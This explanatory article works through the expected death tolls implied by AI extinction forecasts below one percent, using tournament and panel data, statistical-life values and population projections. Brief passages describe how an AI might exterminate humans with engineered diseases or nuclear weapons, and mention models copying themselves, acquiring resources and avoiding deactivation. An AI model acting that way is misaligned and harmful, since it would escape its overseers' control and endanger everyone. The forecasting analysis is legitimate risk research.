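# Expected deaths implied by AI extinction estimates below one percent, compared with risks society pays to reduce

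## What is an expected death toll, and how is it set against spending?

A danger's expected death toll is the probability that it occurs multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If several outcomes are possible, the results are added together. This allows comparison of dangers that differ in both likelihood and number of deaths. Governments use this calculation to decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. Since the early 2000s, a few lawyers, economists and philosophers have applied it to human extinction, and more recently to extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

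Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary enormously, and some forecasters put it below one percent for the period up to 2100. About eight billion people are alive today, so even a small probability of extinction implies a large number of expected deaths. Much of the argument over these low estimates is about whether that number belongs beside the expected deaths from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear accidents, and whether government spending on those hazards implies that more should be spent on reducing the risk from AI. Both comparisons depend on a few quantities that are easy to mix up.

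### From a probability to a yearly figure

If a dam above a town has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of bursting and killing 10,000 people, the expected deaths are 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 a year. A 1-in-100 chance each year of a smaller spill that kills 50 would add 0.5, for a total of 10.5, but the examples below ignore the spill. In almost every year the dam holds and nobody dies, and in a very rare year it bursts and kills 10,000 people. Ten is the average over many years or many similar dams.

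Human extinction can happen only once, so its expected death toll cannot be read as an average over repeated events. The probability has to come from judgement, and the expected toll is only as reliable as that judgement.

Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, made the same calculation for the tsunami that struck the Indian Ocean in 2004. If a tsunami that kills 250,000 people comes once a century on average, the expected toll is 2,500 deaths a year. Sirens and evacuation training cost money every year, so they have to be compared with a yearly loss. Posner thought that warning systems would easily be worth their cost and that moving people away from most coasts would not, although relocation would save more lives.

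Forecasts of AI extinction usually come as one probability for a long period, and the simplest way to annualise them is to divide by the number of years. That gives the average exactly. It gives only an approximation to the chance of the event in a given year. If the risk is the same every year and P is the probability over n years, the yearly probability p satisfies 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = P, which gives

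p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

Dividing the total risk P by the number of years slightly understates the annual risk, because it ignores that extinction in one year rules out extinction in later years. For small P, the relative shortfall is about P/2. With a 1% risk over 75 years, division gives 0.01333% a year and the exact formula gives 0.01340%, so the error is negligible for estimates under one percent. It grows with the total risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley convert a 17% risk of global catastrophe per century to 1.85% per decade, where division would give 1.7%. For a 50% risk over a century, division gives an annual figure that is more than a quarter too low.

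Variation in the risk from year to year is a bigger problem than the formula. Shulman and Thornley note that the critical period for AI might be more than a decade away. If so, a yearly average over the whole century overstates the danger in the next few years and understates it later. Annualised expected deaths can be compared with a yearly budget, but they do not forecast the deaths in any particular year.

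### The value of a statistical life

Governments weigh deaths against money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government will spend, across many people, to prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 for a measure that lowers their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) stress in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* that this value is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk. It is not the amount a person or government would pay to save somebody from certain death.

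The evidence comes from people's choices and from surveys. Wage studies compare pay in jobs with different rates of fatal injury, using statistics to adjust for other differences between the jobs and the workers. Other studies look at what people spend on bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags. Both kinds of study use real choices, but it is hard to isolate the part of a wage that compensates for danger. Surveys can describe exactly the risk that a policy addresses, provided the respondents understand the question. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European agencies on surveys, and the choice of method affects the result. Robinson and colleagues put the US agencies' figures for 2015 at between $9 million and $10 million, and the figure of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at about $4 million. Lower incomes across the OECD account for only part of that gap.

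The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes, not a change of method. But in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by its rules on fine particles and ozone, saying its past valuations were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

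Poorer countries have lower values because their people have less to spend. An average American would apparently give up nearly $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 cut in risk. In a poor country that could be most of a year's income, and food and housing come first. Few researchers have measured the trade-off in such places, so analysts usually extrapolate from the US:

value in target country = US value × (target income ÷ US income)^e,

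where e, the income elasticity, expresses how steeply the value falls as income falls. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, used e = 1 and found averages of $0.36 million for low-income countries, $10.29 million for high-income countries and $3.76 million for the world. (These are international dollars, which buy in each country what a US dollar buys in the United States.) With e = 1.5 the low-income average drops to $0.06 million, a sixfold change from an assumption on which there is very little evidence.

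Adjusting the value of a life for income does not rank the moral worth of lives, a point that *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* also makes, but it does change the totals. That study puts the cost of Covid-19 deaths at $29.4 trillion with values adjusted for income, and at $75.8 trillion with the US value applied everywhere. A count of expected deaths avoids the issue because it gives every person the same weight.

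### Average spending, marginal cost and willingness to pay

Suppose the dam's owner spends $5 million a year on inspection and repair, and the 1-in-1,000 chance of a burst remains despite this work. The owner is considering two projects. A new spillway would cost $30 million a year and lower the chance of a burst to 1 in 1,250, reducing expected deaths from 10 a year to 8. A siren would cost $1 million a year and let half the town escape, reducing expected deaths from 10 a year to 5.

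| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending per expected death | $5 million ÷ 10 | $500,000 |
| Total willingness to pay to remove the risk | 10 × $14.2 million | $142 million a year |
| Cost per death averted, spillway | $30 million ÷ 2 | $15 million |
| Cost per death averted, siren | $1 million ÷ 5 | $200,000 |

The owner spends $500,000 per expected death, against a value of $14.2 million, but that average isn't enough to judge whether a particular safety measure is worth buying. It is the same for the spillway and the siren, even though the spillway costs more per death averted than the US government would pay and the siren costs far less. The $142 million is the most that complete safety would be worth, not the amount the owner should spend, and complete safety may not be available at any price.

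For global catastrophes, the cost per death averted is the hardest of these numbers to find. Shulman and Thornley propose a set of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost at most $400 billion over a decade. They judge that these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, that would save 181,500 American lives at about $2.2 million each or, counting everyone in the world, five million lives at $80,000 each. The estimates of lives saved and cost per life depend on the 0.1 points, which they defend as a low bar but do not derive from data.

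The application of this arithmetic to human extinction goes back to Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, in the book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Posner priced extinction by a large asteroid at $600 trillion: six billion deaths, doubled to allow for future people who would never live, at $50,000 each. The $50,000 was a hundredth of a conventional value, a discount that Posner applied to any probability below one in a million. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review of the book, found none of the arguments for the discount persuasive. (Superintelligent machines also appear in the book, but Posner set them aside as decades away from being a real threat.)

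Posner then divided annual spending on asteroid defence, about $4 million, by the $600 trillion. The result, roughly 1 in 150 million, is the annual probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. Posner argued that if the real probability is much higher, society should spend more. Posner called this "inverse cost-benefit analysis", and much of the later comparison between AI and other risks uses a version of it.

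Parson's main objection to Posner's rule is that it compares totals, while the decision to spend more depends on what the extra money does. Let L be the loss, E the spending and P(E) the probability that remains after spending E. The best budget for society minimizes E + L × P(E). If P(E) = k ÷ Eᵃ, for some constants k and a, the minimum lies at E = a × L × P. Posner's rule sets E = L × P, so it is right only when a = 1, which means that doubling the spending halves the risk. If a is 0.1, doubling the spending removes only about 7% of the risk, and the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss. Parson points out that if no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the risk. If a cheap measure removes a risk completely, the right amount is far below the original expected loss. Parson still tolerated the rule as a rough guide when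 spending and expected loss are orders of magnitude apart, which is how Posner used it.

In 2007, Jason Matheny estimated the cost-effectiveness of protecting humanity from extinction-level asteroids. Shulman and Thornley object that he counted future generations but judged the result by cost limits that governments had set with present people in mind. Newberry (2021) updated the estimate with newer data on impacts in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* applied the approach to engineered diseases.

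The most direct application to AI is Jones (2025), *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, which separates willingness to pay from the effect of spending. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. To estimate how much to spend, Jones multiplies the value of the lives at risk, about 1.8 years of consumption per person, by the percentage fall in risk from a one percent rise in spending. A cautious guess of 0.01 for that factor gives about 1.8% of national income. The $100,000 figure is also open to question, because the value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks. Parson reports that it stays constant only below roughly 1 in 1,000, so simple multiplication may not be safe for a 1% risk.

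### Residual risk

The dam's ten expected deaths a year are a residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with existing protection in place. Suppose that without inspection the chance of a burst would be 1 in 100. Expected deaths would then be 100 a year, and the $5 million prevents 90 of them, at about $56,000 each. This is an excellent use of money, but dividing the $5 million by the ten remaining deaths gives $500,000 per death, which makes it look nine times worse. Better protection leaves fewer expected deaths to divide by, so the spending looks more wasteful, and cutting the budget for that reason would raise expected deaths again.

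Estimates of expected deaths from asteroid impacts, for example, fell as astronomers learned more about the same asteroids. Open Philanthropy, a US funder of research and charities, collected successive official and expert estimates: about 150 deaths a year in a 2003 NASA report, 91 in a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, and 64 in a 2012 presentation. In the intervening years, astronomers had been finding the large asteroids and checking their orbits, and each one that turned out to be harmless lowered the expected toll.

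A forecast of AI extinction also takes protection into account, but most of that protection does not exist yet. A forecaster who gives a probability for the period to 2100 is also predicting what governments and companies will do about the danger. Jones's model has separate terms for the risk with no mitigation and the risk that remains after spending. A published estimate corresponds to the remaining risk, given a level of effort that the forecaster assumes but rarely states. Two people might both answer 0.5%, one because they think AI is nearly harmless, the other because they expect a large and successful effort to make a dangerous technology safe. Extra spending would achieve little if the first person is right. If the second is right, the low number depends on future spending, and dividing this year's AI safety budget by the expected deaths compares money already committed with a risk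 that decades of further work are supposed to have reduced.

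## Which estimates put AI extinction below one percent?

The best-documented estimate below one percent comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Most of the other published figures below one percent come from the same tournament or from the institute's later projects, so they are less independent than they look.

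### How the forecasters arrived at their numbers

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally every team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at each stage, and their teammates voted on which explanations deserved cash prizes.

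In the tournament, extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog review of the results, this threshold is very hard to reach, because people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive even a nuclear war. Participants with low forecasts for AI similarly argued that killing nearly everyone would be an enormous logistical task, that an AI would have little reason to spend resources on people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Participants with higher forecasts replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies that do not exist yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

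Accuracy on the long-range questions was difficult to reward, since a small bonus payable in 2100 would motivate hardly anyone. For short-range questions, the organisers set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. For long-range questions, they asked each participant for a personal forecast, which earned nothing for accuracy, and rewarded them for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public with questions that resolved quickly. People who predicted superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. The tournament's published medians come from the personal forecasts, and so from the method that did worst in that test, although participants had far more time and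 discussion than a typical survey allows.

The table shows the medians, with the number of forecasters in brackets. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Group | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters (88) | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores (16) | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
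| AI experts (29) | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores (5) | Extinction | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters (88) | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts (30) | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the extinction risk after 2050 and put the risk for 2030 at one in a million. They also thought a catastrophe was more than five times as likely as extinction, so a low extinction estimate leaves out most of the disasters they feared from AI.

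The two groups gave nearly identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record provides a base rate. The experts' estimates were seven or eight times higher than the other group's for extinction from nuclear war and from AI, neither of which has a precedent.

### The variants: 0.088%, 0.225% and 1%

The 0.088% estimate comes from the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers. The AI experts who did best on the same measure, known as reciprocal scoring, gave 0.24%, but there were only five of them. If people who understand the views of others also make better long-range forecasts, the lower numbers deserve more weight. Hadshar notes some evidence that reciprocal scores go with accuracy over short periods, but none yet for long ones. Superforecasters also led in reciprocal scoring because they were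 better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so familiarity could explain their lead even if they have no greater insight into AI.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the individual answers, reports that seven forecasts of AI extinction, about 4% of the total, were exactly zero, and that superforecasters made six of them. The median does not show how far individual forecasts fall above or below it. If one of the 88 superforecasters moved from 0.5% to 20%, the median would not change, but the group's average would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. An expected death toll based on the median therefore reflects a typical forecaster's estimate, and a toll based on the group's average could be much higher.

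After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters answered a further survey, this time assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that change the world as profoundly as such systems would. The median forecast of these 78 people rose from 0.225% in the tournament to 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% for extinction by 2200. Among the AI experts who answered, the forecast for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%. The survey question referred only to "human extinction", without the tournament's 5,000-person threshold, so the two sets of answers are not perfectly comparable.

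The superforecasters' low estimate thus depended partly on doubt that AGI would come in time to matter. In the same survey, they gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. Multiplying 13% by the 1% conditional risk gives 0.13%, more than half of their overall 0.225%, though this is a rough guide because medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with 2047 as the median year. That implies a chance between 50% and 80% by 2070. If they still put the risk after AGI at 1%, AGI by 2070 would contribute between 0.5% and 0.8% to the extinction risk. The estimate would remain below one percent, but it would be two to four times the 0.225%. This calculation assumes that the 2022 and 2026 surveys meant roughly the same thing by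 AGI.

### Did argument move anyone?

Before any discussion, the median forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Four months later they were 0.38% and 3%. The gap in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. They also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried the others were.

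Low engagement might be part of the explanation. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, complained that the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions and that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though each participant saw only a small share of the others. Karger concedes that the experts were volunteers for a four-month project, not a random sample of their professions, and that many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. He doubts the dropouts changed the final medians much, because those who stayed hardly changed their minds.

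In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive study, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, all experts in the field. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

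These percentages are for existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics' 0.12% is lower than the tournament's 0.38%, even though it covers more outcomes, because the institute picked the sceptics for their disagreement with the other group. Their median reflects what committed sceptics believe after long exposure to the opposing arguments, not what superforecasters in general believe.

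The project's sceptics thought powerful AI about as likely as the concerned participants did, but they gave a lower extinction estimate and expected the consequences of AI to unfold much more slowly. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the date at which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future at 2450, and the concerned group put it at 2045. When the question covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

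Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body concluded that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%. Although they had studied the question for weeks, their estimate is provisional, because this one finding would raise it tenfold.

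### Named individuals

Individual researchers who consider extinction very unlikely tend not to give a number. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and the founder of AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Turning this into a percentage requires deciding what counts as a nuclear holocaust and how likely one is. The tournament's superforecasters put a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and nuclear extinction at 0.074%, so LeCun's remark could imply a figure above or below one percent. Of those who do give a number, James Fodor has the lowest in Hadshar's comparison of published estimates, at 0.0005% by 2120.

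Published estimates are more often above one percent. Hadshar's comparison includes 10% by 2120 from the philosopher Toby Ord and 5% by 2070 from Joseph Carlsmith, both for outcomes broader than extinction. Some of these figures are also loosely defined. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents his 25% as a chance of human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the danger at 10% to 20%, has said that anyone who offers such a probability is guessing.

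### How the wording changes the answer

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public through the online platform Prolific. Their first answers resembled those of the specialists, with a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then went back to the same people and, without telling them anything new about AI, showed them eight or ten events with known low probabilities for comparison. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which reduced the AI figure by a factor of 600,000.

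One interpretation is that people who say "2%" often mean only "very unlikely", and can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000 without something to compare it with. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI in an interview and then estimated the chance of extinction at about 15%. But the second set of answers might be no better than the first. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. They may have been ranking AI extinction as less likely than anything else on the page, rather than estimating its probability.

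The institute had not run the experiment on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview in 2024, so it is unclear whether they would react the same way. Both groups have more practice with probabilities, and superforecasters in particular earned their reputation by choosing numbers carefully. But that practice mostly involved elections, prices and protests, where forecasters rarely have to distinguish 0.4% from 0.004%. The wording effect makes any estimate of a fraction of one percent less reliable, and it could mean that participants' true beliefs were lower than the tournament's medians.

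### The record so far

Superforecasters' record on AI, however, suggests that they underestimated its progress. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks: competition mathematics problems, a broad test of academic knowledge, a test of reading comprehension over long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than most participants expected. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

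Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of more recent progress and found that forecasters had again underestimated it, with superforecasters and the general public doing so most and AI experts least.

Over all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that the experts' 3% is right and the superforecasters' 0.38% wrong. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Most importantly for the low estimates, the institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions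 and their views of long-term risk, including the risk from AI.

Faster progress affects the extinction estimate mainly if forecasters gave a low number because they expected AI to arrive late. The conditional forecasts show that this was partly true of the superforecasters. But Astral Codex Ten argues that most participants already expected AGI by 2100 under at least one of the tournament's definitions, and that their real disagreement was about what would happen afterwards. Benchmarks provide little evidence about that. When the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their answers. The tournament led the review's author to lower a 33% estimate of AI extinction risk to between 20% and 25%, but no further.

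### Newer forecasts, of a different event

More recent figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a global catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This is nearly the same as the tournament's question about catastrophe. It is not a question about extinction, since a disaster that killed one person in eight would count.

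The experts answered for two versions of the near future. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
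| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. *Introducing LEAP* summarises an earlier survey in which the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress.

Even for rapid progress, these experts gave lower estimates than the 30 AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 12%. This suggests that the tournament's gap between experts and superforecasters was partly due to which experts took part. It does not show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the panel is larger and has different members.

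The institute's summary of the ninth survey includes no forecast of a global catastrophe from superforecasters, so their best available figure is still the tournament's 2.13% by 2100. The summary does include their forecast of much smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters are therefore not sceptical about harm from AI in general.

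The summary contains no forecast of extinction either, but the tournament's results allow a rough estimate. In the tournament, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and AI experts' was 25% of theirs. If those proportions held for the 2026 panel, its answers would correspond to an extinction risk of 0.4% to 0.5% under slow progress and 1.8% to 2.5% under rapid progress. The range for rapid progress may be too low, because an AI that surpasses the best humans at everything could presumably kill the last survivors more easily than the systems most forecasters had in mind in 2022.

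## How many deaths do the low estimates imply without future generations?

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. With a world population of 8.3 billion, that implies about 31.5 million expected deaths. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the UN projection for 1 July 2026 as 8,300,678,395. The table multiplies this population by each of five probabilities, then divides by 78, the number of years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, to give expected deaths per year.

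| Probability by 2100 | Who gave it | Expected deaths | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Superforecasters, assuming AGI by 2070 | 83 million | 1,060,000 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters | 31.5 million | 404,000 |
| 0.12% | Sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration | 10 million | 128,000 |
| 0.088% | Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 7.3 million | 94,000 |
| 0.01% | Nobody (an illustration) | 830,000 | 11,000 |

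The calculation assumes that extinction kills everyone. The tournament's definition allowed up to 4,999 survivors, too few to affect these figures. The 0.12% estimate, from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), also covers an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, which some people would survive, so 10 million expected deaths is an upper limit.

Some published estimates are far below 0.01%. James Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% by 2120 implies about 41,500 expected deaths, or roughly 400 a year. The members of the public who lowered their answer to 1 in 30 million after seeing a list of other rare events gave an estimate that implies fewer than 300. Estimates below one percent can therefore imply anywhere from a few hundred to tens of millions of expected deaths.

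The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year and malaria about 600,000. The superforecasters' estimate implies 404,000 expected deaths a year, a third of the road toll and two-thirds of the malaria toll. At a 1% risk of AI extinction, expected deaths a year nearly equal the road toll, and at 0.01% they equal a little over three days of road deaths. But road deaths happen every year, whereas a 0.38% risk means a 99.62% chance that AI extinction doesn't happen this century.

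The yearly average also doesn't show that the superforecasters expected most of the risk to come after 2050. They put the risk by 2030 at 0.0001%, which gives 8,300 expected deaths, or about 1,000 a year over eight years. With the population held at 8.3 billion, their forecasts imply 124,000 expected deaths a year from 2031 to 2050 and 581,000 a year from 2051 to 2100.

### Who would be alive when it happened

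Multiplying by today's population treats a future extinction as if it happened now. If it happened in 2080, many people alive today would already have died of other causes, so the calculation overstates the deaths among them. It also leaves out the billions of people born in the meantime whom the extinction would kill, so it understates the total deaths.

UN population projections show how large the second error is. In the medium projection, world population is 8.5 billion in 2030 and 9.6 billion in 2050 (Population Institute, 2025). It peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The projection could be wrong, but probably not by enough to matter much here. The United Nations (2024) now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier, and at a 0.38% chance of extinction, that revision changes expected deaths by less than three million.

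The first error concerns how many people alive today will still be alive in a given year. People born this year will be 74 in 2100. Pew Research Center's *5 facts about how the world's population is expected to change* projects 2.4 billion people aged 65 or over in that year, and the survivors must number fewer than that because the group will include people not yet born. A rough estimate applies a standard mortality curve to today's age structure and assumes that lifespans lengthen. According to GlobeChart's *World Population & Demographics*, life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2024 and should reach 77.4 by 2054. If it keeps rising at about that pace, about 6.6 billion of today's 8.3 billion people will be alive in 2050, 4.2 billion in 2075 and 1.4 billion in 2100.

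The total risk is 0.38% in every row of the next table, and only its timing changes. The third row follows the superforecasters' forecasts, with about 8% of the risk between 2031 and 2050 and 92% after 2050, spread evenly within each period.

| Timing of the risk | Expected deaths, present people | Expected deaths, everyone alive at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early: all in 2030 | 31 million | 32 million |
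| Even: spread over 2026 to 2100 | 20 million | 37 million |
| Late: as the superforecasters forecast | 17 million | 38 million |
| Latest possible: all in 2100 | 5 million | 39 million |

Using the superforecasters' timing, the simple figure of 31.5 million is almost twice the expected deaths among people alive today and about a sixth below the expected deaths among everyone alive when extinction occurs. The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores expected the danger even later, with about 98% of their 0.088% probability falling after 2050. Their estimate implies about 3.7 million expected deaths among people alive today and 8.8 million among everyone alive when extinction occurs.

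The relevant column depends on whose deaths count. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) discusses moral views on which benefiting people is good, but creating more people is not good or is much less good. Some of these views count only people who exist now, while others count anyone who will exist by the time of the disaster. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. Planting it harms its victims even though none of them has been born yet.

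The choice between counting only present people and counting every victim matters most for a late extinction. An extinction in the 2090s would kill far fewer of the people alive today than one in the 2030s, but slightly more people in total, because the population will be larger. Neither column includes prevented lives, the people who would never be born because humanity had ended.

### From deaths to years of life

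An expected death toll counts a child's death and a 90-year-old's death equally. Counting lost years of life instead gives the child's death more weight and makes the timing of extinction more important.

Lewis used a simple method. The world had 7.6 billion people, with a mean age that he put at 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 70.5 − 38 = 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion life-years. His mean age looks high, since Visic, in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, gives a median age of only 31.1 today. With newer inputs the same method gives

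8.3 billion × (73.3 − 31.1) = 350 billion life-years.

This isn't exact either. The mean age is somewhat above the median, so using the mean would lower the result. But life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, so anyone who has reached adulthood can expect to live beyond it. Lewis's subtraction gives an 80-year-old a negative number of remaining years. Adding up the survivors from the mortality estimate year by year avoids both problems and gives about 400 billion life-years, or 48 for each person alive today.

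A 0.38% risk of extinction tomorrow would mean an expected loss of about 1.5 billion life-years. On the superforecasters' timing, the expected loss to present people is only about 430 million life-years, because the 17 million expected deaths would each take an average of 26 years of life. The later timing roughly halves the expected deaths among present people but cuts their lost years by more than 70%, since most of those still alive would be old by then.

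The loss per death falls much less for everyone alive at the time. About 24% of people will be 65 or over in 2100, compared with 10.6% today, but the population will also include children with nearly their whole lives ahead of them. Lewis expected ageing to reduce the years lost per death somewhat, though not dramatically.

He also considered adjusting for years lived in poor health. This would lower the totals, but probably by less than half, because halving them would imply that the average survivor lived with a disability about as serious as blindness or major depression. The totals would rise if those who avoid extinction lived extremely long lives, since each death would then mean many more lost years than today's life tables suggest.

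### Disasters that leave survivors

An AI disaster could kill a large part of humanity without killing everyone. The superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 includes 0.38 points for extinction, which leaves about 1.75% for catastrophes with survivors. Each of these would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people at today's population, so the minimum addition is

1.75% × 830 million ≈ 14.5 million expected deaths.

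Adding the expected deaths from extinction brings the total to about 46 million. The true total is probably higher, because most catastrophes with survivors would kill more than the threshold. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, though over decades rather than five years. If the average AI catastrophe with survivors also killed 20%, such catastrophes would add 29 million expected deaths to those from extinction. At 22%, they would add as many as extinction itself.

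Catastrophes with survivors matter even more to forecasters with very low extinction estimates. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave 0.088% for extinction, compared with 0.38% for the whole group, but 1.82% for catastrophe, not far below the group's 2.13%. Their extinction estimate implies 7.3 million expected deaths, and catastrophes with survivors add at least 14.4 million. Using their estimates instead of the group's reduces expected deaths from extinction by 77%, but reduces the combined minimum only by about half, from 46 million to 22 million.

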